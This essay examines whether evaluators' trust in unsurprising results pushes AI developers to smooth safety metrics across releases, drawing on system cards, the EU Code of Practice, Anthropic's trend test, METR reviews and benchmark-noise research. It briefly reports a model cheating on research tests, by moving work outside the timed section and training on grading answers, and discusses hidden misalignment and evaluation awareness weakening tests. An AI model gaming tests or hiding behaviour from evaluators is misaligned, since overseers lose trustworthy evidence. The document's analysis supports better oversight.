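# Evaluator preference for predictable AI systems and the incentive to smooth safety metrics

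## Safety metrics, the people who judge them, and what smoothing means

AI developers test new models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before release and publish many of the results. A safety metric is a number that summarises how a model behaves on such a test, such as the share of harmful requests it answers. Most published metrics appear in a system card (some developers prefer "model card"), a document released with the model to report its tests. An evaluator is anyone who judges a model by these numbers, whether an auditor, a regulator, the developer's own review board, or the maintainer of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

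Evaluators have usually seen the previous model's results, and a very different result needs an explanation. If they trust unexpected results less than expected ones, a developer has a reason to publish safety metrics that barely change between releases, even when the models' behaviour changes a lot. Company managers have a similar reason to even out the profits they report from year to year, a practice that accounting researchers call income smoothing.

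### From a test run to a published number

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an evaluation as giving an AI an input and then applying grading logic to the output. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, sorts safety evaluations by what they measure: what a model can do when pushed (capability), what it tends to do by default (propensity), and whether safeguards hold when a model tries to get around them (control). A high score is worrying on a test of weapons knowledge but reassuring on a test of how often a model declines harmful requests.

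Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a typical propensity metric. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages and graded whether each response helped with the harm. The "harmless response rate" is the share of responses that did not help. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, which makes its violation rate 5.33%.

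Several of Anthropic's decisions affected that figure. It tested the final snapshot of the model without the monitoring it applies in production. It graded conservatively, so a response that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail could still count as a violation. It also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%, a violation rate of 0.47%, which is about one eleventh of the rate without the prompt. Fable 5.1 ranked last of five Claude models without the prompt, but came within 0.01 points of the best of four with it. Anthropic publishes both sets of figures, and a reader who saw only the first would think the model less safe than a reader who saw only the second.

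OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main metric, which is the share of responses that do not violate OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built the test from conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A 5% violation rate at OpenAI therefore does not mean the same thing as one at Anthropic.

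Comparing scores within one company is also difficult. OpenAI introduced these difficult conversations because models were already scoring near the top of its older tests, and it says scores from earlier cards should not generally be treated as directly comparable, since policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic attributes differences between its new and old figures for the same models to "routine evaluation updates". In the Fable 5.1 card, it also replaced one set of tests on influence operations with a broader and stricter one. These are mostly good reasons, as people learn little from a test that every model passes. But someone who wants to follow one behaviour across six releases will seldom find comparable scores for all of them.

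### Who relies on the numbers

The developer is the first to rely on safety metrics. Grey and Segerie describe "evaluation gates", points where further development or release depends on test results. OpenAI used such a gate when it required Astra to pass a set of alignment evaluations before internal use. Anthropic has a team that looks for holes in the company's capability and safeguard reports. A member of the team describes this role in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* as a second line of defence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives a less flattering account of how the company judges risk. In this account, the new model is moderately more capable than the last one, the numbers go up, and Anthropic decides whether they cross a threshold. Mowshowitz adds that the decisions are good most of the time.

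Outside assessors often start from the developer's own numbers. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten business days. It then drafted a summary for the system card, and Anthropic could review and edit that summary before METR signed off. METR (2026) accepted the same terms for its assessment of Mythos 5.2. METR's judgement and Anthropic's therefore share much of their evidence, though this doesn't make METR's conclusions wrong.

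Regulators are also involved. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It engages external testers under that framework, and the testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions.

Some researchers, policymakers and customers have only the published documents. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards, totaling roughly 476,000 words, and reports that developers often test different things or run the same benchmark under different settings. Checking the results is even harder. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card because they depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets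 or configurations that Anthropic does not offer publicly.

In these conditions, the easiest thing to understand about a new number is probably how much it differs from the old one, and developers often write with that comparison in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 first describes the model's results on harmful requests and user wellbeing as "broadly comparable" to those of Claude Opus 5, then notes a slightly lower harmless response rate.

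### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who call an AI system predictable may mean that it is consistent, that they can forecast its failures, or that it resembles the model before it. An argument for one of these does not automatically support the others.

Consistency means that the same input gives the same result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it by giving a model the same task several times. If the model succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the average over all tasks is the model's outcome consistency. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail, but only 0.04 if three succeed. Two models with the same average success rate can therefore differ in consistency. A model that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of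 1, while a model with a 50% chance of success on every task has a consistency close to 0 over many runs. A perfectly consistent model can still be unsafe, because it may answer the same harmful request every time.

Forecastability means that someone can tell in advance where a system will succeed or fail. Rabanser and colleagues, who call this "predictability", check whether a model's stated confidence matches its results, so that tasks it rates at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) looks at predictability from outside the model, using six imaginary self-driving systems with the same expected performance, 62.5%. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's depends on fog. Two of the six have either no pattern or one too complicated for a simple rule to capture. A passenger would be better off in a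 car whose failures follow a rule, and the paper even argues that the field should put predictability ahead of performance.

Continuity means that a new release scores close to its predecessor, or close to a trend line through earlier releases. Surprise, its opposite, is the gap between a measured result and what the evaluator expected, whether the result is better or worse. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For an evaluator who expected no change, the surprise is 32.5 points, the difference between the two scores. It is smaller for one who knew that OpenAI had changed its training to make refusals more robust.

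A model can be consistent and easy to forecast even if it behaves quite differently from the previous model. A new release can also have exactly the same average score as its predecessor but fail on an entirely different set of requests.

The case for consistency and forecastability is strong, and it comes from fields with long experience of dangerous machines. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably, and they point out that aviation authorities require flight-critical software to run deterministically. Little of this case applies to continuity. Knowing that a car fails in fog is much more useful to a driver than knowing that its overall failure rate equals that of last year's model.

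Continuity has some value as evidence. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* covers forecasts of a model's performance made before training, and a developer that gets such forecasts right probably understands something about what it is building. A match is informative, though, only if the result could have differed from the forecast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones, and lists the possibility of sudden change with scale among the limitations of its argument.

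### Smoothing, inflation and a real improvement

Smoothing means making choices that cause reported results to vary less from release to release than the behaviour they describe. It differs from inflation, which means making choices that improve every reported result, whatever this does to the variation. The following example uses six imaginary releases and assumes that someone knows the true violation rate of each, in percent, where lower is better.

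| Release | True rate | Smoothed record | Inflated record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.27 |
| Average change between releases | 1.60 | 0.04 | 1.60 |

The smoothed record has the right average but the wrong figure for every release. A review board that investigates any model above 2.5% should look into releases 2 and 4, but the smoothed record gives it no reason to. The record also shows a slight improvement, from 2.2 to 2.0, although release 6 was worse than release 1. Release 5 had less than half the violations reported for it, but nobody outside the company would think to ask what went right.

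In releases 1, 3 and 5, the developer reports a worse figure than the true one. This makes sense if evaluators reward steadiness as well as low violation rates, or if an excellent result now would make the next ordinary one look like a decline.

The inflated record hides the level instead. Every release looks 0.8 points safer than it was, release 5 looks nearly perfect, and the review board again sees nothing above 2.5%. But a reader can still see that release 2 was the worst, release 5 was the best, and release 6 was worse than release 1. Someone who later learned the size of the bias could add 0.8 to each figure and recover the true figures, whereas no single correction would repair the smoothed record. Constant inflation also doesn't help with an evaluator who dislikes surprise, because the average change between releases is still 1.6 points.

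A developer could combine smoothing and inflation, for instance by reporting 1.3% every time. But they are different practices, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Grey and Segerie use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances, which is closer to inflation.

Smoothing also differs from fabrication, which means reporting a number that no test produced. A developer can smooth a record using only real measurements. Both of Fable 5.1's violation rates were real, and they differed by a factor of eleven. Smoothing does not require an intention to deceive either, because it is defined by the effect of the developer's choices on the record.

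A real reduction in variation is not smoothing, but it is the hardest case to distinguish from it. Suppose the developer learned to control its training better, and the six models had actual violation rates of 2.2, 2.1, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0%. An honest record would then be identical to the smoothed one, so readers could not tell from the published figures which they were seeing. Averaging many runs of the same test on one model is also not smoothing. It reduces run-to-run variance, the spread of results when the same model repeats the same test, and gives a better estimate of how the model behaves.

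### Three questions

Review rules, benchmark design and the reasoning behind them are evidence of whether evaluators reward low surprise, which may be true of some evaluators and not others. Developers' ability to produce low surprise artificially depends on how much freedom they have to choose tests, settings and what to publish. If evaluators reward it and developers can produce it, developers have a motive and a means, but neither that nor a flat series of published scores would establish that they have done so. Showing that the models' behaviour varied more than the published record requires another measurement of the same models or access to the test runs behind the scores.

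## How regulators, auditors and developers' own review rules treat surprising results

Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer can skip several outside checks on a new model if it closely resembles one that has already passed a risk assessment. Developers sign the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

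### Europe's exemption for familiar models

The exemption starts from a "safe reference model". This is either a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, or one whose developer completed a full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these duties. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

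- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the two models, for instance in design or safeguards, would foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

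| Duty under the Code | Ordinary model | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Yes | Yes |
| Report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with a justification of the status |
| Independent external evaluation | Yes, if the developer can find qualified evaluators | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | No |
| New report every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Yes | No, if the status covers every identified risk |
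| Published summary of the report | Where needed to assess or reduce risk | No |

Under the benchmark condition, a model can qualify if it scores 20 points below its reference on a test of hacking skill but not if it scores 20 points above it, although the two results are equally surprising. The Code therefore gives developers a reason to keep measured capability at or below an earlier level. That reason is probably weak for a flagship model, which a company sells on its improvements. It is stronger for cheaper versions and routine updates, where an external evaluation takes time (the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations) and may produce awkward findings.

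The developer makes the comparison itself and decides which benchmarks are relevant. The Code limits this freedom somewhat by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a serious effort by testers to bring out the model's abilities, and a safety margin for measurement error. The AI Office sees the justification, but the public may not, because the duty to publish a summary no longer applies. Outsiders can therefore end up with the least information about the models that have supposedly not changed.

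It is also unclear whether an exempt model can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a developer could make ten releases that each score one point above the last, an increase it considers too small to matter. The tenth would score ten points above the original reference, with no independent external evaluation along the way. The requirement that a reference model complete the *full* risk assessment may rule this out, since an exempt model skips part of it.

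Other parts of the Code encourage developers to look for surprises. Developers must do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and must update their report if a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. When a developer sets its safety margin, it must consider how accurate similar assessments have been, so a record of correct forecasts may justify a smaller margin. This rewards results that match the forecast, even if they change abruptly. A developer could achieve this by forecasting well or by choosing tests that are likely to confirm its forecast.

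### When a model jumps above the trend

Anthropic compares its new models with a trend line. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. As of April 2026, a model would cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, roughly by compressing two years of it into one. Anthropic introduced a test for this acceleration in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published that month. The company reasons that if overall progress has not sped up, AI has probably not accelerated it, and that the cause of any speedup needs to be investigated.

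The test requires a single capability number for each model. Anthropic adapted an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method best known from educational testing, to put models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Because the method estimates these values together, each model has to be tested on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

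Anthropic then plots the index over time, keeping only the models that set a new high, and fits one straight line to the points before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a rise of 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 20 points a year after it would give a ratio of 2. Anthropic tried the three models before Mythos Preview as breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Progress had sped up, but the amount depended heavily on the choice of breakpoint.

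Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its research:

- **Human advances.** Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they had made the advances without significant help from AI. The company called this its most direct evidence and also the part it could least substantiate in public.
- **Timing.** The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it. Any acceleration would be due to earlier models. This is a fair point, but it also means that a steady slope could not have cleared Mythos Preview.
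- **Productivity.** Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also depends on computing power, however, and Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below a factor of two. It estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.
- **Early claims.** Staff made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. On follow-up, the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind.

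Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this conclusion mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, not on the index. The officer judged from everyday use of the model inside the company that it was not close to replacing senior researchers.

The surprising result led to an investigation and an explanation, but no penalty under the policy. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, mostly because of its hacking ability, but said the policy had not required this. The four reasons would not have been needed for a model on the trend line. Claude Opus 4.7 later fit the earlier trend.

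A developer could probably make a bend like this one look smaller by choosing different benchmarks. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable set could emphasise or de-emphasise the model's strengths. Most existing benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score imprecise. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledged that this is a selection too. The card gives no sign that Anthropic chose them to flatten the curve. Anthropic also introduced the test in the same card that reported the bend, which suggests it was not trying to hide one.

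A steady slope, the test's other outcome, deserves more suspicion than it gets, because it need not mean that AI is contributing little. If human work adds 10 index points one year and 6 the next, while AI adds the missing 4, the line stays straight. Hiding a full doubling this way would take a much larger coincidence, so the test is still useful near the threshold. But it could miss the early stages of the feedback loop that Anthropic wants to detect.

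### Earlier models as evidence about later ones

Evaluators also use trends when their tests can't measure a model's full abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities, but METR described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

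Anthropic makes a similar argument about misalignment, meaning model tendencies that conflict with what the developers intend. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed experience with earlier models under its prior expectations. In the August report, it gives such experience as the first of four arguments against severe hidden misalignment. The other three rest on experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment tests.

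METR, an outside reviewer, has accepted part of this reasoning. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to sabotage its users or developers in ways that lead to catastrophe. Opus 4 might have misaligned reasoning that never appears in its written thoughts, or it might recognise a test (evaluation awareness) without mentioning it. Either would weaken the alignment tests, and METR thought Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule them out. METR still considered significant sabotage unlikely, given experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

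METR also agreed that Anthropic's conclusion covered later models within a defined scope, including Opus 4.1. METR based this partly on unpublished information about how the two models differed. This resembles the European exemption, in that an assessment of one model also covers models close enough to it.

This argument's weakness is that the reassuring experience comes partly from the same kinds of tests. If those tests miss a type of misalignment in one model, the clean result becomes a reason to expect a clean result from the next. Anthropic also cites observation of deployed models, which is a more independent source. METR asked the company to clarify how much weight it put on evaluation results, informal tests and "the continuity argument". It also recommended that Anthropic make more advance predictions about a model's performance, partly to "surface any surprising developments". Reviewers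 can check forecasts written before a test, which helps because almost any result can look on-trend afterwards.

### Agreeing with the rating but not the evidence

METR has scrutinised expected results as well. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models as very low. METR criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but would probably have disagreed if it had to rely on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make and still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

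The October review of the August report reached a similar split verdict. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was lightweight and based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

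For automated research, METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the basis for this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

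These reviews count against the idea that evaluators simply reward the results they expect. The ratings were unsurprising, but METR still examined the arguments for them and found those arguments inadequate. However, it accepted the low rating all three times, despite the developer's weak support for it. The reviews don't show whether METR would have accepted a surprising rating with equally weak support, because they include no such case.

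Anthropic's own risk ratings have also risen. In an April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August it rated the risk low, up from very low in February, and most press coverage led with that change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A company trying to keep its ratings steady would not have published the increase, though publishing it did bring attention that an unchanged rating would have avoided.

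### What auditors, securities regulators and the FDA expect

Financial auditors have had rules for unexpected figures for decades. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard AS 2305 covers substantive analytical procedures, in which the auditor estimates what a figure should be, decides how large a difference is acceptable without further investigation, and compares the estimate with the company's books. The auditor must investigate any larger difference. Management's explanation normally needs other evidence to support it. If no explanation holds up, the auditor must test the figure in another way.

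The figure an auditor expects can differ from last year's. Consider an imaginary hotel with 200 rooms at $120 a night. At 70% occupancy it should earn about $6.1 million a year from rooms. If occupancy then falls to 55%, the auditor should expect about $4.8 million and question a second report of $6.1 million, because steady results are suspicious when the underlying business has changed. An audited company still has an incentive to stay within the auditor's tolerance, but it cannot do so just by repeating last year's figure. An AI evaluator could reason the same way about a refusal rate that stays at 98% after a developer has rebuilt its safety training, although few outsiders know enough about the training to form such an expectation.

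Section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review listed companies' disclosures regularly and to consider certain factors when scheduling reviews. One is a cruder signal, a share price that is significantly more volatile than other companies'. Another is a material restatement (a later correction of published results). Size also counts, whether or not anything unusual has happened. Managers who want fewer reviews therefore have some reason to avoid announcements that would move the share price sharply. However, the SEC must review every listed company at least once every three years, so a company with a stable share price cannot avoid review altogether. The restatement factor also makes smoothing riskier, because a company that has to correct its smoothed figures gives the SEC a reason to review it sooner.

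The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats planned changes to AI medical devices differently from unplanned ones. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications, how the company will develop and validate them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, a maker of software that reads chest scans might specify an update that raises the share of tumours detected from 85% to at least 90%. Even a large improvement could then go ahead without a new application, because the FDA has already reviewed the method and the criteria for success. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application, even if it makes the device work better.

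Under such a plan, the company gains from saying in advance what it will change and how it will check the result, and it doesn't need to keep performance flat. The European exemption offers a comparable saving to a developer whose model scores no higher than before, which is a worse thing to encourage if the aim is to learn how models are changing.

### Less scrutiny or a better verdict

Apart from the formal reasons for distrusting an unexpected result, it makes sense to scrutinise surprising results more closely because reviewers have little time and unusual results are often where the problems are. In two of the research tests for the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found that the model had cheated. In one, it moved the work outside the part of the program that the test was timing, and in the other, it trained a forecasting system on the answers used for grading. Automated checks covered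 every run, and people also reviewed all of the top-scoring runs by hand, which was sensible because an implausibly good score is a natural place to look for cheating.

A hypothetical example shows both the strength and the limit of this defence. Suppose developers release 20 models and a reviewer has time to investigate four. Four models have surprising results, and two of them have a serious hidden problem, as does one of the other 16. Investigating the four surprising models finds two problems, while picking four models at random would find 0.6 on average, but it misses the problem among the other 16.

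Now suppose that the developers of the two surprising models with problems learn the rule and smooth their results. The two models that still look surprising have no problems. The reviewer investigates both, then picks two of the 18 ordinary-looking models at random, and finds 0.33 problems on average. The rule worked very well before developers could control what triggered it, but now it does worse than picking all four models at random, which would find 0.6 on average. A minimum like the SEC's three-year cycle partly protects against this.

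A rule of this kind need not favour steady models in the verdict. Under the European exemption, a developer still has to show that the risks are acceptable, and the slope-ratio test only determines whether Anthropic has something to explain. These rules reduce the scrutiny of familiar models, whereas the argument from earlier models can also change the conclusion, because it treats resemblance to an earlier model as evidence of safety. Less scrutiny may be reason enough for a developer with something to hide to smooth its metrics. Other developers have a weaker reason, since they would only save time and money.

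An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would give evaluators safety records with the same average and the same supporting evidence, some steady from release to release and others uneven. They would record how long each evaluator spent investigating each record and what rating they gave it. If evaluators spent less time on the steady records but rated both kinds equally, steadiness would be leading only to a lighter review. If they also rated the steady records as safer, they would be favouring steadiness itself.

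## How benchmark maintainers select and score for stability

Benchmark maintainers can favour stability by dropping tests whose results vary too much to show which model is better. They can also give higher scores to models that behave the same way each time they attempt a task. Neither practice compares a model with its predecessor, so both give developers less reason to smooth their safety metrics than the European exemption does.

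### Choosing tests with steady readings

Researchers who build training data have published rules for screening benchmarks. They compare two data sets by training a small model on each and testing both models, which works only if the scores depend more on the data than on chance. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) kept benchmarks on which small models scored above random guessing, improved steadily or almost steadily during training, and scored similarly after training on different random samples of the same data. They chose eight, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

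Others have since adopted similar rules. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which describes a multilingual data set, turned the criteria into numerical measures and added a requirement that the ranking of two models not keep flipping. Of the 197 tasks tried in nine languages, 84 were kept. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another data set, selected 11 tasks in much the same way. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) went further by giving credit for smoothness itself. Contestants designed benchmarks for models early in training, and half of the total score rewarded "smooth and informative learning curves". A quarter of the total depended on scores rising steadily through training, and another quarter on how strongly scores correlated with earlier ones from the same training run.

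*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, proposes judging benchmarks by their signal-to-noise ratio. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the group's mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores of one model's last several checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by their mean. For example, if a group of models averages 50% and ranges from 40% to 60%, the signal is 0.4. If one model's last checkpoints average 50% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise is 0.02 and the ratio is 20. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratio would be 4.

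Heineman and colleagues then checked whether a high ratio helps researchers make better decisions. They took models of several sizes that other researchers had trained on 25 data sets, and counted how often the ranking of two small models matched the ranking of two large models trained on the same data. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with this agreement, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised agreement by 2.6 points over the full exam, despite using far fewer questions.

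Selecting tests by their signal-to-noise ratio favours those that give nearly the same score for neighbouring checkpoints of one model and very different scores for different models. A test on which every model scored 98% would have almost no signal, so a maintainer using the ratio would reject it. A large jump between two releases would make a test look better, so this kind of selection doesn't favour flat records.

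### What a noise filter can remove

Some noisy questions are flawed. Heineman and colleagues found that, of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, 10 were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so the link is modest.

Other questions are noisy because the model's behaviour really changes between checkpoints, as when one checkpoint answers "yes" and the next answers "no". *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives two examples. The developers removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, because models oscillated between the two answers. They also left CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what short programs do, out of their average because it was too noisy, even though it measured a unique capability. Both decisions make sense for someone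 choosing training data, but they make the average less informative about what the models can do.

On a safety test, a filter like this could remove the most important results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models the same harmful requests under different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). Each request received a stability score, which was 1 if the responses always fell into the same category, such as refusal or compliance. More than half of the requests scored 1, but 14.3% scored below 0.8. A maintainer who dropped every request below 0.8 would lose the ones on which the models' refusals were least dependable.

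An imaginary safety test has ten equally weighted categories of harmful request. The violation rate is always 1% in nine of them, but in the tenth it swings between 2% and 20% from one checkpoint to the next. Three successive releases have rates of 2%, 20% and 5% in that category, so their overall rates are 1.1%, 2.9% and 1.4%. If the maintainer removes the tenth category for being noisy, all three releases score 1.0%. The maintainer only wanted a cleaner test, but the record is now smooth and no longer shows that the second release was much worse than the others.

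Requiring steady improvement during training creates a similar problem, because it excludes tests of any behaviour that appears midway through training and later fades. Rare failures are also likely to look noisy because there are so few to count.

The screening projects described here all tested abilities such as reading, mathematics and programming, so they are not evidence that maintainers of safety benchmarks filter this way. Maintainers can also reduce noise without removing anything. The *Olmo 3* developers ran more examples of some noisy tasks, and Heineman and colleagues averaged scores over several checkpoints. For a safety test of a released model, running more examples is better than averaging, because an average would include checkpoints that users never get.

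### Scoring agents for consistency

Rabanser and colleagues score AI agents on four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it handles technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does.

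The formula for outcome consistency follows from the variance of a result that can only be success or failure. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs therefore gets the same score as one that fails in 90% of them, and an agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1.

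Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with a version of the Brier score. After each task, they ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. They square the gap between that confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), average the squares over all tasks and subtract the average from 1. For an agent that is 90% confident, the squared gap is 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. An agent that fails every task and reports 0% confidence each time therefore gets a perfect score for predictability, as it does for outcome consistency.

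They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research and reasoning tasks from GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time. The newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed.

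The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They want users to treat safety as a hard constraint. Their separate safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, can still be the same for rare severe violations and more frequent minor ones. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1) on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) on 4% of tasks.

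### When every attempt has to succeed

Repeated runs can also be scored with pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. Researchers can estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate for two attempts is 60%. Unlike outcome consistency, pass^*k* gives no credit for reliable failure.

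The table compares both measures for four imaginary models that each receive 100 harmful requests, with a refusal counting as success.

| Behaviour | Average refusal rate | Outcome consistency | Chance of refusing all eight attempts, averaged over requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always refuses every request | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Always answers every request | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Refuses each request 90% of the time | 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
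| Always refuses 90 requests, always answers the other 10 | 90% | 1.00 | 90% |

The last two models have the same average but different weaknesses. Someone who tries every request eight times will get answers to about 57 requests from the inconsistent model and only 10 from the consistent one. But the consistent model always answers those 10 on the first attempt. If those 10 include the most dangerous requests, the consistent model may well be worse, and neither measure would show this.

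Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured repeated success on OSWorld, a set of tasks that an agent performs on a desktop computer. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. Removing the randomness from the models' word choices didn't reliably help. Without that randomness, two of three smaller models succeeded on all three attempts more often, and the third did so less often.

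When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, GPT-5's rate of succeeding three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. A maintainer can therefore raise a consistency score by rewriting the test, without any change to the model, so these scores are comparable only between models that took the same version.

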